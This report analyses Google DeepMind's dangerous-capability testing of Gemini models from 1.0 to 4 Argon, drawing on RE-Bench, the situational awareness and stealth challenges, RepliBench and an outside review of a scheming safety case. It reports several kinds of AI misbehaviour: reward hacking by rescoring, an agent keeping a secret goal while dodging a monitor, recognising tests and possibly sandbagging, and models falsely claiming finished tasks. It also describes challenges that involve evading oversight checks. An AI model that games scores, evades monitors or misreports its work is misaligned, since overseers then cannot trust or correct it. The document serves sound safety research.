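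The RE-Bench results are useful but narrow evidence about self-proliferation. In early 2024, Gemini 1.0 failed every unguided run on the task of implementing a research paper. A little over a year later, 2.5 Pro sometimes beat experts on other machine learning tasks, so it would probably have done much better on the three self-improvement tasks in the original set. The results don't show that it could have earned the money to pay for its servers.

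### Situational awareness and the outside testers

The situational awareness tests consist of 11 challenges in which an agent has to use what it works out about its own situation to pursue a goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no successes in 50 trials on eight of them. It did best on a challenge called Disabled Tool, succeeding 42% of the time. The Gemini team counted only two of the other three challenges as solved, so the model evidently had too few successes on the third.

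Fifty failures in a row on a challenge show with 95% confidence that the agent's true success rate is below about 6%, provided the trials are independent. Ten failures in a row, the usual number in the self-proliferation tests, show only that the rate is below about 26%.

On a separate set of stealth challenges, the model did moderately well overall, with low success rates on three out of five.

The team concluded that the model often failed to reason through its situation to a credible strategy and sometimes struggled with long-term planning. An agent would need both skills to sustain itself, so this is indirect evidence that 2.5 Pro would have found full self-proliferation difficult. It is weaker evidence about the separate steps, because an agent can install a model or create a wallet by following instructions, with little understanding of its circumstances.

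Readers also can't tell how much Gemini had improved since Gemini 2.0. Google said in the May card that it had revised the situational awareness and stealth tests so much since then that the results were "incomparable".

An outside group also tested 2.5 Pro for what the Gemini team called "autonomous systems risks". The group looked at whether the model could, and would, secretly pursue goals its users didn't want, rather than at self-proliferation. The tests covered deceiving users or developers, scheming when that was an effective strategy, and sabotaging other language models.

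The group judged that the model could scheme about as well as other models it had evaluated, and not well enough to cause catastrophic harm. It thought minor harms were possible, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Gemini 2.5* does not name the group or give its scores.

The outside testers had several weeks with the model and could turn its safety filters down or off. But they used the May preview, not the version that went on general release in June, and they could see only the model's responses, not its internal workings. The published summary of their work does not cover earning money, renting computers or making copies of the model.

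### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

In August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google DeepMind ran its full set of Framework tests again because it considered the difference from 2.5 Pro exceptional. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had not reached the critical levels for machine learning research, autonomous hacking or instrumental reasoning.

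Its RE-Bench average was 0.96, close to matching the task authors' solutions. Set beside the earlier figures, this looks like a big step:

| Model | RE-Bench result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, March version | 10–30% of expert performance | Apparently a typical attempt |
| 2.5 Pro, March version | 0.73 | Average across tasks, by METR's method |
| 2.5 Pro, June report | 50–125% of the best human solutions | Range of the best runs across tasks |
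| 2.5 Deep Think | 0.96 | Average across tasks, by METR's method |

Yet Google described Deep Think's performance as broadly similar to that of 2.5 Pro, better on some tasks and worse on others. This is most likely because later versions of 2.5 Pro had already improved on 0.73, but the June report gives a range instead of an average, which can't be compared directly with 0.73. Treating the difference between 0.73 and 0.96 as the gain from parallel reasoning would probably overstate that gain.

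The card does narrow down the alert threshold. Google wrote that Deep Think fell short of it and still lagged behind human performance overall. If Google was comparing average scores, human experts must average more than 0.96 on these tasks, and the threshold must be higher still.

Deep Think solved three of the 11 situational awareness challenges, one more than 2.5 Pro. Google considered this result comparable to those of earlier models and not concerning. It released the model before outside testers had finished checking it for deceptive alignment, relying on its own tests in the meantime. Those tests used a preliminary version of Deep Think that differed slightly from the public one, though Google didn't believe the differences affected its conclusions.

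The model reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. In response, the company took measures to block dangerous answers, monitored for misuse and made sure it could close abusive accounts. Its internal safety council reviewed a safety case before the launch. Because there was no longer an autonomy threshold, a similar increase in self-proliferation ability would not by itself have triggered these steps.

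## Gemini 3 to Gemini 4: what the latest reports measure instead

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published detailed safety results the same month, a much shorter delay than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company concluded that the model had reached no Critical Capability Level. The report gives no result for self-proliferation, self-replication or acquiring resources. It uses "proliferation" to mean the risk that AI might make it easier for malicious people to develop dangerous AI.

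The cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the four Flash models from 3.5 to 3.8 don't give a self-proliferation result either. Three of those Flash models also have no new scores for machine learning research or situational awareness, because Google relied on its tests of an earlier model.

| Model | New tests | Machine learning research | Situational awareness and stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro, November 2025 | All domains | RE-Bench average of 1.04 | Solved 3 of 11 and 1 of 4 challenges |
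| 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | All domains | RE-Bench average of 1.27 | Near-perfect on three awareness challenges; stealth similar to 3 Pro |
| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Hacking | Refers back to 3.1 Pro | Refers back to 3.1 Pro |
| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | Hacking | Refers back to 3.1 Pro | Refers back to 3.1 Pro |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | All domains | Below the alert threshold; no score on the card | More aware than 3.1 Pro, similar stealth; no scores on the card |
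| 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | None named | Refers back to 3.7 Flash | Refers back to 3.7 Flash |
| 4 Argon, October 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | No significant speed-up of Google's research as a whole | Assessed under "Loss of Control" |

Google concluded that the models up to 3.8 Flash had not reached a Critical Capability Level or, where it relied on earlier tests, that they were unlikely to have reached one.

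### Gemini 3 Pro's research scores

Google DeepMind again used RE-Bench without the two tasks that need internet access. The agent had 16 attempts of two hours each at the other five. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of them and scored roughly twice as high on the other two, Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry. In the first, the agent uses small training runs to choose settings for a much larger one, and in the second, it speeds up a fine-tuning script.

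The gain on Scaling Law Experiment is the more informative of the two. The agent can't see its scores on this task, so the average attempt counts instead of the best, and Gemini 3 Pro could only double the result by doing better work across its attempts. An agent trying to improve itself without human help would often also lack feedback on which of its ideas had worked.

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, slightly better than the solutions written by the tasks' authors, which score 1. Google DeepMind still called the result "substantially below" its alert threshold. It also used the result to conclude that the model had not reached the lower of its two research thresholds, which concerns faster AI progress. It argued that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, and that a model is therefore unlikely to speed up AI progress much "so long as performance on this benchmark remains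 low".

That reasoning works well for a model that fails the tasks, but it is much weaker for one that matches the authors' solutions, because a score of 1.04 is low only compared with a threshold that Google has not published. A high score on a narrow test neither shows nor rules out that a model can speed up research.

Google's testers also found an attempt at reward hacking in the RE-Bench transcripts. With a little time left, the model decided to score its work again in case the score came out higher by chance. If scores vary by chance, an agent can raise its best score by repeatedly rescoring the same solution without improving it.

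### Hacking skills and whole attacks

Hacking is relevant to self-proliferation because an agent could use it to steal a model's weights or to extort money. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard exercises, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and passed the alert threshold for hacking. Each exercise tests one difficult part of an attack, such as writing a program to exploit a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 newer and more realistic challenges, which require carrying out an attack from start to finish.

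Gemini 1.5 Pro had shown a similar pattern on the self-proliferation tasks, passing many milestones but completing no task. The comparison isn't exact, because the 13 new challenges are harder and are not just the old exercises joined together. The scoring also favours the old exercises. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each one and counted it as passed if any attempt succeeded. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 53% of the time.

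For these tests, Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps and better tools than earlier models had, including web search. It acknowledged that the results can't be strictly compared across generations, but said it cared more about measuring the newest models accurately than about keeping the tests the same. That is a sensible priority for safety, though it makes the rate of improvement harder to measure.

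The web search tool also shows that Google was willing to let an agent look things up online in at least some dangerous capability tests. The old self-proliferation tasks may still not have been possible under the same rules, because opening an email account or renting a server requires more than a search tool.

### Situational awareness, stealth and suspicion of tests

Google DeepMind tested situational awareness and stealth because it had identified three main ways a misaligned model could cause severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and distorting decisions. It argued that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a very capable human to do any of these. In all three, the model stays where its developer put it and misuses the access it already has, so the list does not cover self-proliferation, in which an agent leaves, rents a server and supports itself.

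In one situational awareness challenge, called Max Tokens, a setting limits the agent to very short outputs, but its task requires a longer one. The agent has to notice the limit and edit its own configuration file to remove it. This is a small-scale version of acquiring resources, since the agent gains the ability to write longer outputs. But the file is already on its machine, and the agent doesn't need money to edit it.

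In Strategic Rule Breaking, a stealth challenge, the agent works in customer support. It can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the agent has to work out how the checks operate and break the rules when it is unlikely to be caught.

Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of the 11 situational awareness challenges. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also solved three awareness challenges. Gemini 3 Pro improved noticeably on two awareness challenges, one about reading logs and one about approved directories, but scored much lower than the 2.5 models on a stealth challenge called Oversight Pattern. Its stealth total is hard to compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's because that model faced five challenges. Google DeepMind used a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro for these tests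 and expected the final version to perform similarly.

Outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. They also found it better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, though it did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. Google accepted both findings but replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. Google's reasoning follows the advice of Shevlane and colleagues to judge danger by capability, but it is less reassuring for models that are better at those two skills.

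A capability test is also informative only if the model tries to pass it. Google's testers looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly to avoid being flagged as dangerous, and found no examples. In some transcripts, though, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that its surroundings were artificial. In an easier version of Max Tokens, it wrote that the task was "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". Once it suspected a test, it could have behaved differently because of that, even if it didn't.

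In another transcript, the testers had told the agent to pursue a secret goal at all costs and warned it that they would stop it if a monitor flagged its outputs too often. After two warnings, the agent reasoned that being stopped would also make it fail its main task. It considered giving up the secret goal to stay running, but decided to continue with it. An agent can therefore treat staying in operation as useful without valuing it for its own sake. This is one of the motives people worry about in self-proliferation, but here it depended on a goal the testers had given the agent.

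### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, mostly in its optional Deep Think mode. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average RE-Bench score of 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. The model was still below the alert threshold. Unless Google has moved that threshold, an agent can average 27% higher than the benchmark authors' solutions on this scale without reaching it.

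The card gives details for one task. On Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent cut the running time of the fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution takes 94. Google described this as double the human baseline score. It is certainly twice as fast, but the usual formula gives a different score:

(47 − 300) / (94 − 300) = 1.23

Applying the formula to the logarithms of the times is a reasonable way to score speed, and it gives about 1.6. "Double" therefore seems to describe the speed, not the normalised score.

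Google didn't publish scores for the other tasks, so readers can't tell how widely the model improved. If the average covers the same five tasks, the rise from 1.04 to 1.27 is a total gain of 1.15, which could be about 0.23 on every task or much more on one or two. Deep Think mode might account for some of the rise, although the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that this mode gave results consistent with Google's original assessment of Gemini 3 Pro.

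Situational awareness improved more sharply. The model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including Max Tokens. Google DeepMind still judged the model to be below the alert threshold for misalignment, because its results on the other challenges were inconsistent and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's.

An agent that can reliably find and change the settings that limit it has a skill that would help it keep itself running. For instance, the skill would help it fix its own software after a crash or notice that it was about to run out of memory, though someone would still have to pay for the server.

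### The Flash models and results carried over from earlier tests

Google doesn't run every test on every model. Its policy is to run a new assessment when a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better than the last one it tested. According to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google relied on the Gemini 3 Pro results for 3 Flash. It did something similar for three of the next four Flash models.

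In the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), Google DeepMind wrote that the model "excels at agents and coding" but was not materially more capable than 3.1 Pro in ways that mattered for frontier safety. The company retested 3.5 Flash only for hacking and inferred from the 3.1 Pro results that the new model was unlikely to reach any critical level. It used nearly the same wording for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). It recommended both models for "multi-week enterprise processes", though it had published no new test of how well either operates without supervision.

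The benchmark scores that Google published with these models make the inference look less safe. The figures below come from the cards for 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash:

| Benchmark | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 12% | 37% | 49% | 65% |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% | Not given |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 85.8% |
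| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 76.2% | 78.4% | 83.0% | Not given |

Machine learning research is one of the domains in Google's framework. 3.6 Flash scored 21 points higher than 3.1 Pro on a benchmark of machine learning engineering, and four times as high on long software projects. Google may have had a good reason not to count this as a material increase. For example, its safety tests of 3.1 Pro used Deep Think mode, which may be stronger than the setting used for these benchmarks. But Google did not publish the comparison that led to its conclusion.

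The conclusion was probably right anyway. Google built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash and ran a full assessment of it in August. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) shows that the newer model, which scored higher on most of the published benchmarks, was still below the alert threshold for machine learning research. Google explained that the model could handle separate coding jobs but was not independent enough to complete a research project. The card gives no RE-Bench score with this judgement.

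Gemini 3.7 Flash was also the first of these Flash models that Google reported on under the April 2026 version of its framework, which includes a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. The 3.1 Pro tests took place before that level existed, and Google gave no result for the level when it released 3.5 and 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash was more situationally aware than 3.1 Pro and about as stealthy, and Google DeepMind concluded that it did not reach the tracked level. The model could tell when it was in a test but could not get around the test's restrictions.

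The first half of that finding weakens the second. Gemini 3 Pro had recognised some tests as artificial, and if 3.7 Flash can reliably do the same, it could deliberately underperform, or sandbag. Nothing on the card suggests that it did. Google had checked Gemini 3 Pro for sandbagging, but doesn't report on the card whether it also checked 3.7 Flash.

Three weeks later, Google released 3.8 Flash and relied on the assessment of 3.7 Flash. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google wrote that the new model was unlikely to reach any tracked or critical level, and did not mention even an extra hacking test. This is reasonable after so short a gap if the two models are as similar as Google says. The risk is that several small improvements in a row each look too minor to justify new tests. A full assessment every few models limits that risk, if Google keeps to that schedule.

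### Gemini 4 Argon and AI's part in Google's research

In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind assessed the model against the critical and tracked levels. It also examined how AI was already affecting the company's own research. It reported that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that "some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

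This addresses a problem with the earlier reports. The lower research threshold applies to a model that "has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster, and a company can tell whether that has happened from its own records, but not from a set of short tasks. However, the records reveal a speed-up only after it has begun, whereas Google designed its alert thresholds to give a warning beforehand.

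No heading in roughly the first 90 pages of the Argon report mentions self-proliferation, self-replication or acquiring resources. This is only weak evidence that Google didn't test for them, since the loss-of-control assessment has its own threat models and could include such a test. Google also assessed the model for cheating and overreach, which concern how an agent behaves while working more than whether it could support itself.

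Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) gave some of the figures behind the two findings, so they are second-hand here. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and more investment by the organisation.

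The 88% figure is the share of changes that people steered, not their share of the work, because steering a change might take a minute or a day. It is therefore consistent with very different speedups. Suppose that AI makes 12% of changes with no human effort. If it also halved the human time needed for the rest, engineers would get through about 2.3 times as many changes in the same time (1 / (0.88 × 0.5)). If it saved no time on the rest, they would get through only about 1.14 times as many.

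Even the larger figure might have little effect on AI progress, because researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and compete for computing power. If coding took up 30% of a project and became 2.3 times as fast, the whole project would be only about 1.2 times as fast. AI could therefore write most of a laboratory's code without greatly speeding up its research.

A steady trend also doesn't show that AI contributed nothing. If each new improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs more help to keep up its pace, and some of that help may come from AI. Google's finding is about the rate of progress, so it doesn't show what would have happened without AI.

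### Kavukcuoglu's different emphasis

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the Google DeepMind executive who announced Gemini 4 Argon, gave AI more credit the following month, in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. This account is also second-hand, from *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

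The two statements can both be true. AI might have become a major source of progress while the overall rate stayed the same, if progress from other sources had become harder. It is also possible that Google DeepMind released models more often without improving them faster, because each step was smaller. The headline refers to faster releases, and the card dates in Google DeepMind's index are 63 days apart for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, 23 days apart for 3.6 and 3.7, and 20 days apart for 3.7 and 3.8.

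The two statements are harder to reconcile on Argon itself. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and investment. If Kavukcuoglu was including Argon among the recent gains, he was giving a different main cause, or at least an additional one. Reporting a large speed-up in the safety report would also have brought the company closer to one of its own critical levels, while an executive promoting a fast-moving product has reason to emphasise how much AI is helping. The safety report deserves more weight on whether progress had accelerated, because it rests on specific measurements, but neither statement gives outsiders enough data to estimate AI's contribution.

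### From better research to a self-sustaining agent

This evidence bears most directly on the last step of self-proliferation, in which an agent improves itself. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat human reference solutions on short research tasks, and by October AI was doing part of the work of developing Gemini. An agent built on a recent Gemini model could very likely make some useful improvements to its own software.

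Such improvements could also save money. Cutting a fine-tuning run from 300 seconds to 47 lets the same budget pay for more than six times as many runs. Much of that saving is available without a capable agent, though, because the human reference solution already cuts the time to 94 seconds, and the model halves that.

Google's experience is weaker evidence of how far an agent could improve itself alone, because the company's researchers choose the problems, check the results and supply enormous amounts of computing power. An agent on a few rented machines would have none of these. The finding that people still steer most code changes suggests that an agent would be seriously handicapped without human direction, at least for work as demanding as Google's.

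The earlier steps depend on different abilities, such as earning money and keeping a rented server running. RE-Bench tests none of this, because the testers provide the machine and the agent's work ends after two hours. The stealth challenges come closer, but they test whether an agent can hide from an employer's checks, while an agent on a rented server would have to hide from a cloud provider that receives complaints about fraud.

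The closest test to fundraising is in the work on manipulation. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people online and measured whether a conversation with the model changed their beliefs or their willingness to donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than written arguments on most measures but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cause was linked to the topic of the conversation, so the result doesn't show whether an agent could persuade strangers to send money to its own account.

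Ordinary benchmarks may be better evidence for these steps, as Zvi suggested in 2024 when he proposed working out which ones indicate dangerous abilities. Setting up an email account takes much the same skills as OSWorld's computer tasks, on which Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 83%. Installing a model is command-line work, and 3.7 Flash scored 86% on a command-line benchmark. Given these scores, it would be surprising if recent Gemini agents still failed all ten of the original tasks.

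An agent that buys its access from Google can probably also now do better work for less money. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1525 on GDPVal-AA, which compares models on professional work, against 965 for 3.1 Pro. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer the newer model's work about 96% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash's output costs $3.75 per million tokens, less than a third of the price of 3.1 Pro, although the price is due to double in January 2027. Google has published no test of whether an agent running on any Gemini 3 model could find customers and earn more than it spends.

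## How fast the models improved, and how outsiders judged it

Google's published scores come from the ten self-proliferation tasks for Gemini 1.0 to 1.5, and from RE-Bench and the situational awareness challenges for Gemini 2.5 onwards. Google has not published results from both sets of tests for any one model, so outsiders can't combine the scores into a single trend of improvement.

| Model and date | Test | Score | Threshold | Google's conclusion | Comparable with |
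|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Ultra, early 2024 | Self-proliferation | 0 of 10 tasks, 16 of 45 milestones | None yet | Not close on most tasks | 1.5 Pro |
| 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | Self-proliferation | 0 of 10 tasks, 25 of 45 milestones | Autonomy level, no published pass mark | Extreme risk ruled out | 1.0 Ultra |
| 2.0 Flash, April 2025 | Framework tests | None on the card | Critical levels | None on the card | Nothing |
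| 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version | RE-Bench | 0.73 | Alert score above human level, unpublished | Below it | Later RE-Bench averages |
| | Situational awareness | Some success on 3 of 11 | Instrumental reasoning level 1 | Not reached | Later counts, with care |
| 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | RE-Bench | 0.96 | Unpublished alert score | Below it | Other RE-Bench averages |
| | Situational awareness | Solved 3 of 11 | Instrumental reasoning level 1 | Not reached | Other counts, with care |
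| 3 Pro, November 2025 | RE-Bench | 1.04 | Unpublished alert score | Substantially below it | Other RE-Bench averages |
| | Situational awareness | Solved 3 of 11 | Instrumental reasoning level 1 | Not reached | Other counts, with care |
| 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | RE-Bench | 1.27 | Unpublished alert score | Below it | Earlier RE-Bench averages |
| | Situational awareness | Almost 100% on three challenges | Alert threshold for misalignment | Below it | Earlier results on those three |
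| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Research and awareness tests | None on the card | Alert threshold and tracked level | Below both | Nothing |
| 4 Argon, October 2026 | Effect on Google's own research | People steered about 88% of code changes (second-hand) | Substantially faster AI progress | No significant speed-up | Nothing |

### The pace on RE-Bench

The four RE-Bench averages are the longest series that outsiders can compare. They rise from 0.73 to 1.27 in about 11 months, on a scale where 1 matches the task author's own solution. The increases look uneven (0.23, then 0.08, then 0.23), partly because Google tested the models in different modes. It tested 2.5 Deep Think with several lines of reasoning running in parallel, and mostly did the same with 3.1 Pro.

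Improvement looks steadier when results with parallel reasoning are compared separately from results without it. The average rose by 0.31 in both cases, over about eight months without parallel reasoning (2.5 Pro to 3 Pro) and about six months with it (2.5 Deep Think to 3.1 Pro), or 0.04 to 0.05 per month.

Each of these estimates comes from only two models, and a gain of 0.1 may be harder to achieve at the top of the scale than at the bottom, so the figures can't show whether progress was speeding up. They also can't be extrapolated to predict when a model will reach the alert threshold, because only Google knows what score that is.

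### Three challenges out of eleven

The situational awareness results seem to show no progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro had some success on three of the 11 challenges, and half a year later Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro "solves" three of 11. Both models had 50 attempts at each challenge.

Google DeepMind may have used different rules to count the situational awareness challenges that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro solved. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, it defines "solved" only for the hacking challenges, where a single success is enough. Under that rule, both models would have solved three situational awareness challenges. But Google DeepMind had earlier credited 2.5 Pro with solving only two of the three on which it had any success, which suggests a stricter rule. If it also applied the stricter rule to Gemini 3 Pro, the count rose from two to three.

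Neither version measures the models' ability well. When one success in 50 attempts is enough to pass a challenge, an agent that succeeds once gets the same credit as one that never fails. Suppose an older and a newer model both fail every attempt at eight of the 11 challenges. On the other three, the older model succeeds 2%, 10% and 42% of the time, and the newer one 60%, 80% and 95%. Both could score three out of 11, although the average success rate across all the challenges is about 5% for the older model and 21% for the newer one.

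A count can also stay flat while some scores fall. Gemini 3 Pro made clear gains on two challenges, but Google DeepMind wrote that "in many cases" it scored lower than 2.5 Pro on the stealth and awareness tests. The company judged that the two models performed similarly overall, and the scores for each challenge, which it published as a chart, support that better than the count does.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect results on three challenges show why the difference matters. If it had solved no others, its count of solved challenges would again have been three.

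### RepliBench and the skills Google stopped reporting

UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 agent evaluations released in 2025, provides the most direct public measurements of an agent's ability to rent a server and copy itself there. RE-Bench and the awareness challenges don't test those skills.

UK AISI designed it with a version of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace a system failure back to the smaller failures that could cause it. The institute started with an AI system spreading across the internet, worked backwards to four capabilities the system would need, and divided each one into testable skills.

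| Capability | Example task | How the leading models did in the first tests |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider; fool an identity check with a fake document | Good at using providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency; failed the identity check completely |
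| Replicating onto computers | Deploy copies across a network that can then do the same | Struggled |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled to set up deployments that would last |

RepliBench and Google DeepMind's ten tasks both include setting up a Bitcoin wallet, but RepliBench also covers several steps that Google DeepMind's testers did for the agent or left out, such as obtaining a cloud computer and stealing model weights. It is somewhat less realistic, however, because UK AISI ran it in a closed environment and simulated outside services where it could, whereas an agent attempting Google DeepMind's tasks can use the live web.

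UK AISI tested seven leading models. The best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine when the institute used only the hardest versions. This measure is generous because an agent can meet it while failing most of its attempts.

Some failures may also have come from unwillingness. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks on which they had taken no action, refuse to continue after identifying the environment as simulated, and skip parts that seemed ethically dubious. A model that behaves this way might still have the skill to do the task, and someone who stole its weights could train it to stop behaving this way.

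In its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* singled out self-replication as a particularly concerning area of improvement. It quoted Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, who told reporters that AI development "continues to be very, very fast".

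The 60% average, like the share of milestones that Gemini 1.5 Pro passed, is not the chance of completing the whole process. The models were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computers, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI considered the models it had tested unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection throughout.

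These figures are for the best models from any company, and may not apply to Gemini. UK AISI didn't name the seven models when it announced RepliBench, and it wrote that the trends report was not meant to compare particular models or developers. Google DeepMind has confirmed that the institute tested Gemini 2.5, but not that those tests included RepliBench. The trend is still a rough guide to Gemini if Google's models were close to the best available. Zvi considered 2.5 Pro the new state of the art when it came out.

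Other measurements suggest that the pace has continued. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) demonstrated the whole process on vulnerable test servers with downloadable Qwen models, though not with Gemini. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. Task length here is the time a skilled person would need.

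### How Google's testing compared with other companies'

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared AI companies' safety testing twice in 2025. In July, the Future of Life Institute counted the pages in each company's main safety document:

| Models | Whole document | Tests for severe risks | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 36 | 2 |
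| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 5 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | None listed |

Length is a crude measure, and two of these documents cover more than one model. Google did better in the institute's ratings. The institute rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's card "high" for detail on hacking, AI research and misalignment, the same as Anthropic's, and rated OpenAI's hacking section only "moderate". It also credited Google with making its hacking and misalignment tests public. These ratings suggest that Google's card was short but informative, at least after the company added the test results missing in April.

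The half page on outside testing is harder to defend, although Google gave a longer account of those tests in its June technical report.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro again, alongside newer models from other companies. It noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had run their final safety tests on the same version they released, but did not say this about Google. Google's tests covered a wider range of weapons, including radiological and nuclear ones, while Anthropic and OpenAI concentrated on biology. To test AI research ability, Google relied on five RE-Bench tasks. OpenAI used several kinds of test, including tests based on real changes to its own code, and Anthropic added a survey about how its models were used inside the company.

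Neither comparison has a category for self-proliferation. The institute compared tests for weapons, hacking, AI research and misalignment, which are close to the areas Google already reported on. Omitting a self-proliferation score therefore did not hurt Google in these comparisons, and publishing one would have helped little.

### An outside review of the situational awareness argument

Google DeepMind argued that a model needs both situational awareness and exceptional stealth to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. The most detailed outside criticism is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), a review of this argument that took about four person-months.

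The reviewers found the results moderately good evidence that the model couldn't reliably do what the awareness challenges required, but only weak evidence that it lacked the awareness it would need in real use. Most of the challenges involve configuration files. Each takes place in a single session, so the tests would miss anything an agent learned about its situation over weeks and stored in memory. They also objected that Google DeepMind had chosen its pass rate arbitrarily and had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could.

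They also doubted the premise about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, although nobody was hiding anything. The update did so much damage because CrowdStrike had access to a system that could push changes to millions of machines. The example shows that an accident can cause severe harm without stealth, but Google DeepMind's argument was about deliberate harm. An agent trying to do damage more than once would still have to avoid being caught the first time.

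Barrett and colleagues make a stronger point about timing. The argument depends on models lacking situational awareness, but developers are working to increase it because it makes AI products more useful. Barrett and colleagues wanted Google DeepMind to specify which results would invalidate the argument. When they published their review in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was already almost perfectly reliable on three of the challenges.

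Google DeepMind clarified its main claim for the reviewers before they started, and had a chance to comment on a draft of their review. According to the reviewers, the company had already acknowledged several of the same weaknesses in its original paper, including the possibility that a model might deliberately underperform, but expected the argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers praised the company for publishing an argument explicit enough to criticise, and attributed many of the gaps to the state of the field.

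### Disclosure for Gemini 3 and 4

Google disclosed more, and sooner, after Gemini 2.5. It published the Gemini 3 Pro report promptly, and it released a safety statement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October, the day Gemini 4 Argon became generally available.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is several times as long as the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Future of Life Institute counted at 17 pages. It has separate sections on elicitation and independent outside testing, and its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes a section on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. Critics had found the earlier documents thin on these subjects, among others.

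Faster releases make it harder for outsiders to keep up. Google announced its next model 15 days after Argon's general release. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, described it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. Both are relevant to self-proliferation. The review of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety argument took three months, and Google could now release several models in that time.

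### Better models, outgrown tests and danger levels

The claim that the old tests have become too easy is separate from the claim that a dangerous model must be close, and the evidence for each is different. People often take a rising score to mean both.

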